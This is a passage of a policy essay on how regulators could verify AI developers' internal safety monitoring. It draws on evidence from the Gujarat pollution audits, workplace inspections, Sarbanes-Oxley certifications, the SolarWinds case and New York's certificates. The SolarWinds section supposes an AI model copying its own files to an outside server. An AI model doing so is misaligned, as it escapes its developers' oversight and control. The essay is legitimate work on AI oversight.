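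Catastrophic risk from AI easily meets the condition about measurement, because the harm is so rare. It partly meets the condition about differences. The few large developers do similar things, but their models, internal tools and ways of working change so quickly that a detailed technical rule could be obsolete within months. On this theory, lawmakers had decent reasons for choosing frameworks over a fixed list of tests.

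Food safety shows what else such a system needs. American meat inspectors used to rely on the look and smell of carcasses, which do not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant must list what could go wrong at each stage of production, identify the points at which it can control each hazard, and set a limit for each point, such as a cooking temperature. It must also decide how often to check that limit, what to do when a check fails, and how to record all this. The limit is like the threshold at which a frontier AI framework counts a model's abilities as dangerous.

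A meat plant chooses its own limits and does not need approval for its plan, but it breaks the rules if it ships contaminated food, however good the plan looks. Government inspectors may read the plan and all related records, take samples and make their own measurements, so they can check the paperwork against the meat. No American state has given its AI regulator an equivalent power, although the European Commission can run its own tests on a model.

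American rules on chemical accidents address a problem closer to the one AI poses, because the events they aim to prevent are rare. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the US government looked for new ways to prevent such accidents. A 1992 regulation requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, develop procedures to reduce the risk, and make sure that staff follow them. As with AI, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, so an inspector has to judge the analysis and how staff work.

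Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a planning duty requires regulators to involve themselves at several stages of a company's work, and that it leaves real ambiguity about what good management is. This is a fair but limited answer to Edelman and Krawiec. A planning duty can be the right choice for a problem like this one, provided that the state also funds the more expensive part of the model, inspectors who can enter the company, read its records and recognise bad management.

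### Three questions for judging a programme

American prosecutors have had to make such judgements for years, because a company's compliance programme affects whether they charge the company and what penalty they seek. The US Justice Department tells them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith by giving it enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice.

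The question about design corresponds to a design test, and the question about practice to an operating test. The question about resources and authority is meant to detect symbolic structures. At an AI developer, a prosecutor could ask how many people review alerts and how many alerts each of them gets, whether the head of safety testing has ever delayed a release, and what happened to that person's budget afterwards. A company would find it much harder to fabricate several years of staffing records, refused requests and postponed launches than to write an impressive policy.

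The department also tells prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself prove that a programme was ineffective, since no programme catches everything. If every discovered problem counted as proof of a bad programme, companies would have less reason to look, because monitoring would produce the evidence for their own punishment, which is the problem Arlen describes. Penalising companies too heavily for missing something also causes problems. Banks, for example, protect themselves by reporting large numbers of harmless transactions.

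Prosecutors usually investigate after an offence, so they can trace a known failure back through the company and see who noticed it, whom they told and why nobody acted. This gives them an advantage over an AI regulator, which has to assess whether a process works before there is a known failure to trace.

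## Experiments on auditors and inspectors

Regulators in other industries also have to judge companies before anything has visibly gone wrong, and they often rely on private auditors or their own inspectors. Economists have tested some of these arrangements in field experiments. The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories and then had the pollution measured again.

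### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring the state's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

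The court recognized the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and get a new certificate from the board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. As written, these safeguards go further than Illinois's independence rule for AI auditors.

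*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that the safeguards achieved little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the samples. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued to have the audit requirement thrown out because the board did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

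### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that they found eligible for this kind of audit. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, arriving unannounced and measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor. These repeat measurements, called back-checks, tested whether the auditors had reported truthfully.

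In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers scored auditors by the average gap between their readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To see how honest auditors were under the old arrangement, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the other plants near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors about these checks, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. The table compares the two groups at that point. Particulates are the dust and droplets in chimney smoke. The figures for all pollutants are calculated from the researchers' statistical estimates.

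| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Plants that hired their own auditor** | | |
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| **Plants under the new arrangement** | | |
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

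Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. They favoured numbers just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a wide one. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some continued, as the remaining cluster of particulate readings just under the limit shows.

The difference in reported pollution came mostly from the terms on which auditors worked, not from better auditors volunteering for the better-paid work. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked for plants in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it. This suggests that a regulator in a new field does not need to find unusually honest auditors.

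The plants also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The average is also sensitive to a few extreme plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the reports.

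The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or ordered the electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Truthful audits therefore put much more pressure on the dirtiest plants than on those slightly over the limit.

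### Which part of the package mattered

The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues offer two weaker pieces of evidence. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began. The trial did not randomize that pay, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing is suggestive. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked also reported more accurately at plants still under the old arrangement, apparently because they had begun to suspect that someone might check those plants too.

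The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, and occasional back-checks would do little to prevent it. Auditors who received a higher fee but were not checked could keep the money or return some of it to the plant. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid too little could not afford to take the measurements. This is a convincing argument, not an experimental result. The evidence supports stopping companies from choosing and paying their auditors while also checking the auditors' work. It does not show that a state would gain much from adopting only one of these measures.

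The test also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might in time start colluding with the auditors they check. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but both figures depend on several strong assumptions.

### More inspections, and where to send them

Instead of using private auditors, a regulator could send its own inspectors more often. The same researchers tested this in Gujarat at the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

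The paper's explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the board's staff chose where to inspect, they concentrated on the plants they suspected. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the board punished.

The experiment measured the effect of extra random visits but did not compare them with an equal number of extra visits chosen by the board, so the researchers made that comparison using a mathematical model of the board's behaviour. In their simulations, the board's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The factor of three depends on the model being roughly right, while the weak effect of random visits comes from the experiment. The researchers also found that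 the board knew rather little about how much each plant polluted, despite its aggressive targeting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Along with the audit trial, this suggests spending on reliable information before spending on more visits.

Random inspections seem to do more for workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the team detected no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

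The study's choice of data matters for AI. American employers must keep logs of injuries, and most earlier researchers used them. But inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the employer to keep better ones, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous when it is getting safer. Levine notes that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The team therefore counted workers' claims for injury compensation, which employers had no new reason to record differently after an inspection.

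Despite its title, the study is not quite a randomised trial. The US Department of Labor noted in its review that the researchers did not know which workplaces had been entered in the random draw. They had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region, and inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The department rates the causal evidence as moderate. The study also measures only an inspection's effect on the inspected firm, so it would miss any benefit from the chance of a visit making every firm more careful.

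A later study by the same team covered 13,251 of the more hazardous American workplaces, some of which the federal agency picked at random for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The team's preregistered analysis gave a weaker result, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work. Being picked cut serious injuries by 3% over about four years, and a result that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing.

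Part of the gap between 3% and 9% arises because the lottery did not fully separate the two groups. About a fifth of the workplaces picked were never inspected, and 24% of those not picked were inspected within the next three years. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain even in the best-designed test. Johnson and colleagues agree with the Gujarat team about targeting. They calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they would do the most good.

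### Laws that require a plan

None of these experiments tested management-based regulation, the type of law that AI developers now face and that *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends for AI. The closest evidence comes from 14 American states that, in the 1990s, began to require manufacturers to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 plants and compared those under such laws with the rest. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place.

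This is encouraging for a type of law that critics suspect of producing mostly paperwork. But state legislatures, rather than random assignment, determined which plants had to plan, and a state that passes such a law may differ from its neighbours in other ways that reduce pollution. The plants also report their own releases to a federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper about similar state programmes, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. In Gujarat, where someone did verify the figures, many were false. Bennear also studied routine pollution, which, unlike an AI catastrophe, can be measured every year.

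### What an AI regulator could borrow

A state can choose and pay auditors itself even when the industry is small. It could charge each large developer a fee, as New York will for its AI office, and pay the auditor enough to cover the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in finance. That surely applies to a company whose internal tools change every few months. A single term of perhaps three years, which the developer can neither renew nor cut short, would give the auditor time to learn the systems and no reason to please the developer.

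The lottery matters less when there are few auditors. In Gujarat, it could draw from dozens of audit firms, more firms wanted the work than the trial could use, and the board could easily drop a bad one. If only four organisations can audit a frontier developer and two have recently worked for it, the lottery can only choose between the other two. A regulator could appoint one of them directly and keep most of the benefit, which is that the developer can't replace an auditor who writes an unwelcome report. The threat of dismissal is harder to preserve, because a regulator that disqualified one of the four would lose a quarter of its auditors, and the auditors would know this. In principle, a small market gives each auditor a more valuable reputation to protect, but Duflo and colleagues note that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without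 official oversight.

Back-checks also need large samples, but a regulator can draw one from a single audit. With six developers, re-examining 20% of audits would mean about one a year, far too few to tell a careful auditor from a lucky one. But if an auditor has traced 50 alerts, a second examiner could retrace ten of them, chosen at random. If the auditor had wrongly passed five of the 50, the second examiner would have a 69% chance of retracing at least one of those five. This only works if the developer preserves the records and the auditor keeps working papers that someone else can follow.

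A second examiner can recheck some findings much more easily than others. A factory that pollutes on Monday is usually still polluting ten days later, so the examiner can measure its pollution again. Tests of a model's abilities come closest to this, since another team can repeat them as long as the developer keeps that version of the model. An examiner can also retrace alerts, but an event that set off no alert is much harder to check. If the developer has kept the raw logs, the examiner can search them again with different software. Where nobody recorded what the model did, the examiner can't tell a missed danger from an uneventful week, and a regulator has to plant cases whose answers it knows in the monitoring system.

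Paying auditors for accuracy requires a right answer to check their work against. The Gujarat formula compared two numbers, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its own framework. An auditor paid for agreeing with the second examiner might learn to predict that examiner's opinions. A bonus could reasonably depend on facts, such as when an alert reached the head of security, but it should not depend on the overall verdict.

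A regulator with so few developers could inspect all of them, so it mainly has to choose which teams, models and weeks to examine. The evidence on targeting favours using employees' complaints and incident reports to make that choice. Selecting a small share at random would still be sensible, because tips only come from places where somebody has noticed something. Judging by the American injury logs, if a developer reports twice as many incidents in the year after its first serious audit, the cause may equally be more dangerous models or better record-keeping.

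## Signed statements: financial controls and cybersecurity certificates

A regulator can also ask a named executive to sign a statement that the company's controls work, which costs far less than sending in a second examiner. The threat of a fine or prison for a false statement is meant to make the executive check before signing. Executives at American companies have signed such statements about financial controls for more than twenty years, and researchers have compared many of them with what later came to light.

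### What executives and auditors sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Its main duties apply to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States.

Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report, stating that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls and state that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

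Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report breaks the rules risks a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the false certificate was wilful. Ignorance is therefore a defence. Richard Scrushy, who had run the health care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to be tried under the act, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. He had denied knowing about a fraud to which five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

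Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. A typical control is a rule that the employee who enters a payment can't also approve it. Section 404(a) requires management to assess every year whether these controls are effective, and section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give its own opinion. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the auditor must test the design and operation of controls that an ordinary audit of the accounts would not test.

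Management can't call the company's financial controls effective if they have even one "material weakness". This is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent a material error in the accounts or catch it in time. The company must report a material weakness even if it hasn't yet caused an error in the accounts.

The company hires and pays this auditor, as under Illinois's AI law. But Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them, while Illinois has no equivalent body for AI auditors.

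### How often the statements gave warning

To test whether these reports are true, a researcher needs cases in which a weakness certainly existed when the company signed. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, found such cases among companies that later restated their accounts, meaning they corrected published figures. The researchers selected the companies whose errors they could link to a control weakness, then read the control reports that accompanied the wrong figures.

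Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. Most of the others, and their auditors, had called the controls effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

At that rate, a clean report is weak evidence that a company's controls are sound. Suppose that 10 companies in 100 have a material weakness, that 32.4% of those admit it, and that sound companies always report sound controls. About 97 companies then give clean reports, and nearly seven of them have a weakness. A clean report therefore lowers the estimated chance of a weakness only from 10% to 7%, while an admission raises it to 100%.

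The system may work better than this suggests, because the sample leaves out the cases where it worked best. A company that finds and repairs a weakness before it causes errors in its accounts doesn't have to restate them. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that don't lead to restatements.

Radu and Zanella (2023), whose study GAO summarises, found almost the same share. Auditors had given 34% of the companies with unreliable accounts an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of misstatement or the year before. They had approved the controls of the other 66% and changed their opinion only after the problem became public. Radu and Zanella still concluded that auditors were somewhat effective at giving early warning. That seems fair when the alternative is no warning, but catching about a third of cases would be a poor record for a risk where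 one missed case could kill many people.

Reported weaknesses in financial controls help to find deliberate wrongdoing. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), also in GAO's review, studied 127 frauds and found that auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of them, or 28%. Such reports predicted the discovery of fraud within the next three years.

Whether a company admitted a weakness depended partly on its incentives. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort or if the company had recently changed its managers or auditor. A large AI developer that is raising billions of dollars and buys advice from its auditor would have all three features associated with not reporting a weakness.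 These are only associations, but they fit the results of the Gujarat audit trial.

### Companies that gave warning fared worse

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined what happened to companies that had not reported weaknesses in their financial controls. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the study covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. Among the 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak.

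The researchers compared what happened to the two groups afterwards, allowing for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction to the correction. Companies that had given warning did no better on any measure, and usually did worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the act, was about 6% more likely to take action against them. Class action lawsuits were 5% to 10% more likely, and the chief executive or finance chief was 15% to 26% more likely to leave. The pattern held among companies that showed signs of deliberately misstating their accounts.

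Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that reporting a weakness gives the SEC a stronger case against a company, because the company can't plausibly claim later that it didn't know. This is much the same problem as Arlen's liability enhancement effect, except that the evidence comes from disclosure rather than monitoring.

The comparison is limited because companies that admit a weakness may have worse problems than the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The sample also leaves out companies that reported a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate, so it doesn't show that companies are worse off overall for reporting weaknesses. But the researchers found no sign that the SEC punished companies for failing to report a weakness, and an executive deciding how hard to look before signing had little reason to fear that it would. The researchers argue for stricter enforcement but concede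 that judgements about controls are hard to prove false.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB's inspectors select some of an audit firm's audits, read the files and interview the people who did the work. They do not retest the client's controls, so an inspection is weaker than a back-check, but the audit firm can't influence which audits they choose. The inspectors' main measure is the share of audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence to support its opinion.

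The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) puts that share at 39% for 2024, based on more than 800 audits, down from 46% in 2023. For the Big Four firms, which audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, it was 20%, down from 26%. Such a finding doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors also favour audits they consider risky, and they found this fault in 37% of those, compared with 19% of those picked at random. In 2023, however, the two shares were almost equal, at 40% and 39%.

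The faults they describe would be easy to repeat in an audit of an AI developer. Some auditors tested a control partway through the year and did not check the remaining months. Others relied on reports from the client's computer system without testing whether the reports were complete, or accepted a manager's review of an estimate without examining how the manager had done it. An auditor of an AI developer would make the same mistakes by sampling alerts only from March, taking the list of alerts from the developer's dashboard without checking that it was complete, or noting that the head of safety had approved a risk assessment without asking what that person had read.

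The Big Four have since improved sharply, with their combined rate falling to 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm credited to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton, the two smaller firms whose results came out at the same time, had rates of 34% and 33%.

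CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the results may reflect a change in the PCAOB more than a change in the audits. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also challenge a draft report, and the board can then remove findings before publication. That process is confidential, so this explanation is speculative, as the post acknowledges. A lax inspector also seems unlikely to have found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits it examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026), unless it was protecting only the largest firms.

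Penalties fell too. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 audit-related cases completed in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. Outsiders can't tell from a falling rate of findings whether audits have improved or inspections have weakened. A state that inspected AI auditors would face the same doubt, but could reduce it by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why.

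### What companies pay and what they get

None of this evidence shows that companies would manage their controls as well if nobody had to sign. Members of audit committees told GAO that the auditor's opinion brings rigour and discipline. In surveys from 2019 to 2021 by the consulting firm Protiviti, most respondents named better controls as a main benefit. This is weak evidence, though, because people who run a process tend to think well of it.

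Restatement rates are firmer evidence but difficult to interpret. Many smaller companies, including those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, do not need the auditor's opinion. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show that about 2.5% of these exempt companies made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that did need the opinion and 1.5% of the largest. The rate for newly listed companies with a temporary exemption was 4%. The similar rates for small and mid-sized companies might mean that the opinion makes little difference, or that exempt companies, which face less checking, discover fewer of their own errors, just as workplaces with poor injury logs look safe.

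GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Even an audit costing ten times that increase would take less than half a percent of the revenue of any AI developer that counts as large under the state laws.

Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* reports that witnesses disagreed about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at a congressional hearing in June 2025. Allen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, testified that the act had led young companies to spend less on research and produce fewer patents. Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware argued that companies now put too much into controls at the expense of the reporting itself, and warned that "compliance is not the same as accuracy". John Coates of Harvard Law School was the only witness to praise the act's benefits.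 Allen's objection matters little for developers as large as those the AI laws cover, but Cunningham's does apply, since a developer could have excellent procedures for reviewing test results and still use tests that miss the danger.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's opinion on financial controls. About 81% of companies that file on domestic forms would be exempt, though they account for only 6.5% of publicly held shares by value, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) explains that every newly listed company would also be exempt for at least five years, whatever its size. A newly listed AI developer could therefore be one of the world's most valuable companies and have no outside opinion even on its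 financial controls.

### Why financial control law does not reach AI safety

Listed AI developers such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, already sign the Sarbanes-Oxley statements. A regulator may struggle to argue that these also cover the systems that look for dangerous behaviour in their models, because the SEC made a similar argument about cybersecurity and lost.

In 2023, the SEC sued the American software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, after a cyberattack on the company linked to Russia became public in 2020. Securities law requires listed companies to keep "internal accounting controls" which ensure, among other things, that people use company assets only with management's authorisation. According to Radical Compliance's *SEC Lawsuit Against SolarWinds Gutted*, the SEC argued that computer systems are assets, so a company that lets hackers into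 them has failed to keep the required controls. By the same logic, if an AI model copied its own files to an outside server, its developer would also have failed to keep those controls.

Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the argument on 18 July 2024. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*, his 107-page opinion limits the statute to accounting controls. These include controls that keep false figures out of the accounts, but not software that detects intruders. Monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour would seem to be excluded too.

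A second claim, about escalation, came closer to what AI regulators care about. Listed companies must have disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the people responsible for public filings, and officers' certificates under section 302 cover these controls. The SEC alleged that news of serious vulnerabilities had not reached SolarWinds' senior managers in time, according to a law firm's note on Publicnow (2024). The judge dismissed this claim as well, because isolated lapses do not show that a reasonably designed system has failed. An AI developer therefore needs a way to get news that matters to investors to its executives, but one lost alert would not prove that it lacked one. A danger that threatens the public but not the company's finances might fall outside these rules.

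Only a narrower claim survived, which alleged that SolarWinds and its security chief had misled investors about access controls and passwords (Morrison Foerster, *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds and Its CISO*). *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the SEC later acknowledged the company had followed several of the practices in its public security statement. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it, and on 20 November they filed jointly to dismiss the whole case.

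One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the SEC said that the dismissal did not reflect its views on other cases. Still, anyone who wanted to use financial control law against an AI developer that ignored its alerts would have to persuade a court not to follow that ruling. Fraud law still applies to a listed developer that tells investors about monitoring it does not do, much as California's ban on misleading statements protects the public, but it does little to constrain a developer that makes no promises.

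### New York's certificates

A state can instead write a certificate for the particular risk it wants companies to look for. New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which will house the state's AI office, has done this for money laundering and for cybersecurity.

The New York Department of Financial Services' money laundering rule, known as Part 504, took effect in 2017. It requires banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters to monitor transactions for suspicious activity and certify their monitoring programme every April. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML* (2016) lists what the programme should include where applicable. The institution must set alert thresholds to suit its own risks, test the whole system before and after launch, and document the reasoning behind its detection rules. It also needs a procedure for investigating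 alerts, adequate funding and qualified staff. Most of this list would suit an AI developer's internal monitoring if "transactions" were changed to "model actions".

Either the whole board or a senior officer certifies that they have reviewed the necessary documents, that they have taken "all steps necessary" to confirm compliance, and that the programme complies to the best of their knowledge. If the certificate covered only what signers knew, they could avoid certifying a known problem by not looking for one. Certifying the steps as well largely prevents this, because a signer who took no steps has certified something false even if the programme turns out to comply.

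NYDFS weakened the rule before adopting it. The draft would have barred institutions from changing their monitoring to report less suspicious activity merely because they had too many alerts or too few staff. Institutions objected that they needed to reduce false alarms, and the department dropped the ban. It also removed an explicit mention of criminal penalties, although Schulte Roth & Zabel, a law firm, warned that signers could still face criminal liability if the controls were lacking.

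WilmerHale also noted that the rule does not explain what an institution should do if it knows in April that its programme has a material deficiency. Its officers can sign a false statement or miss the deadline, and either would break the rule.

NYDFS's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, originally had a similar problem. According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company could not certify compliance for a year in which it had discovered any shortfall, however minor or quickly fixed. A careful search would find something almost every year and prevent the company from honestly signing. The certificate therefore added to the incentive not to look, since a company that barely searched could still sign in good conscience.

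NYDFS (2023) changed this by giving companies a choice of two documents, one of which they must file by 15 April.

| | Certification | Acknowledgement of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **What it states** | The company "materially complied" during the previous calendar year | The company did not materially comply with all the requirements |
| **What must support or accompany it** | Data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance | A list of every section the company failed to meet, the nature and extent of each failure, and a timetable for repair or confirmation that it is complete |
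| **Who signs** | The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer | The same two people |
| **What the company keeps** | Supporting records for five years, open to the department's inspection | The same |

An honest executive at a company with problems can now sign an acknowledgement, and the department gets a list of weak programmes with the companies' own descriptions of what is wrong. But the section on certificates doesn't promise lower penalties to a company that files an acknowledgement. If the department used these filings mainly to choose whom to fine, it would repeat the pattern that Rice, Weber and Wu found. A version for AI developers could add a safe harbour for those that acknowledge a deficiency and fix it on schedule, and a separate, larger penalty for a false certificate.

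NYDFS has already treated false certificates as violations. In August 2022, Robinhood Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the trading company Robinhood, agreed to pay $30 million. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services Imposes $30 Million Fine* lists both Part 500 and Part 504 among the rules the department accused it of breaking. The department found that the company had too few compliance staff and still monitored transactions by hand, although it had grown too large to do so. It concluded that the company's 2019 certificates broke the law because the company had not fully complied with either rule. Robinhood Crypto also had to hire an independent consultant to evaluate its fixes. The company did not admit the allegations, according to Shearman & Sterling's *New York Fines Crypto Trading Platform $30M In First-Ever DFS Crypto Settlement* (2022).

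The department does not always bring this charge. In an earlier order against Industrial Bank of Korea, it called the bank's Part 504 certificate inappropriate but did not cite Part 504 among the violations, according to Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto*.

The Robinhood case began with a supervisory examination, a power that the state AI laws do not expressly give their regulators. Several recent cybersecurity cases began only after an attack. In August 2025, the dental insurance administrator Healthplex agreed to pay $2 million over weaknesses that let an attacker into an employee's email in 2021 and exposed the data of tens of thousands of people, as Pillsbury reports. In August 2026, a money transmitter called Order Express settled for $250,000, nearly four years after a ransomware attack encrypted just over half its servers, according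 to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). A regulator that checks certificates only after an attack learns about false ones years late, and that delay would matter far more after an AI catastrophe.

The Order Express settlement is nonetheless a useful precedent for penalising a company that did not look hard enough for risks. The department found, among other things, that the company had not carried out a risk assessment good enough to base its security programme on. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) estimates that the penalty was at least 3.3% of the company's annual revenue. California's maximum penalty for one violation would be a far smaller share of a large AI developer's revenue.

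In all three settlements, the company paid rather than the people who had signed its certificates. Personal liability is therefore mostly a threat, as it was for SolarWinds' security chief, who spent two years as a defendant before the SEC dropped the case. The threat may still affect what executives do before they sign. A chief information security officer whose name will appear beside the chief executive's has a strong reason to put known weaknesses in writing before April. *You've Got Mail*, the law firm Paul Hastings' advice to companies covered by Part 500, recommends assessing the cybersecurity programme before certifying it and keeping all relevant documents. A company that follows this advice looks for weaknesses at least once a year and leaves records that an examiner can check.

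## Enforcement cases in banking: monitoring for suspicious transactions

New York's Part 504 certificates add to a much older federal duty that requires American banks to run internal systems that look for money laundering. Regulators have penalised banks with poor systems for decades, and this is probably the longest enforcement record of any duty on businesses to look for problems in their own operations.

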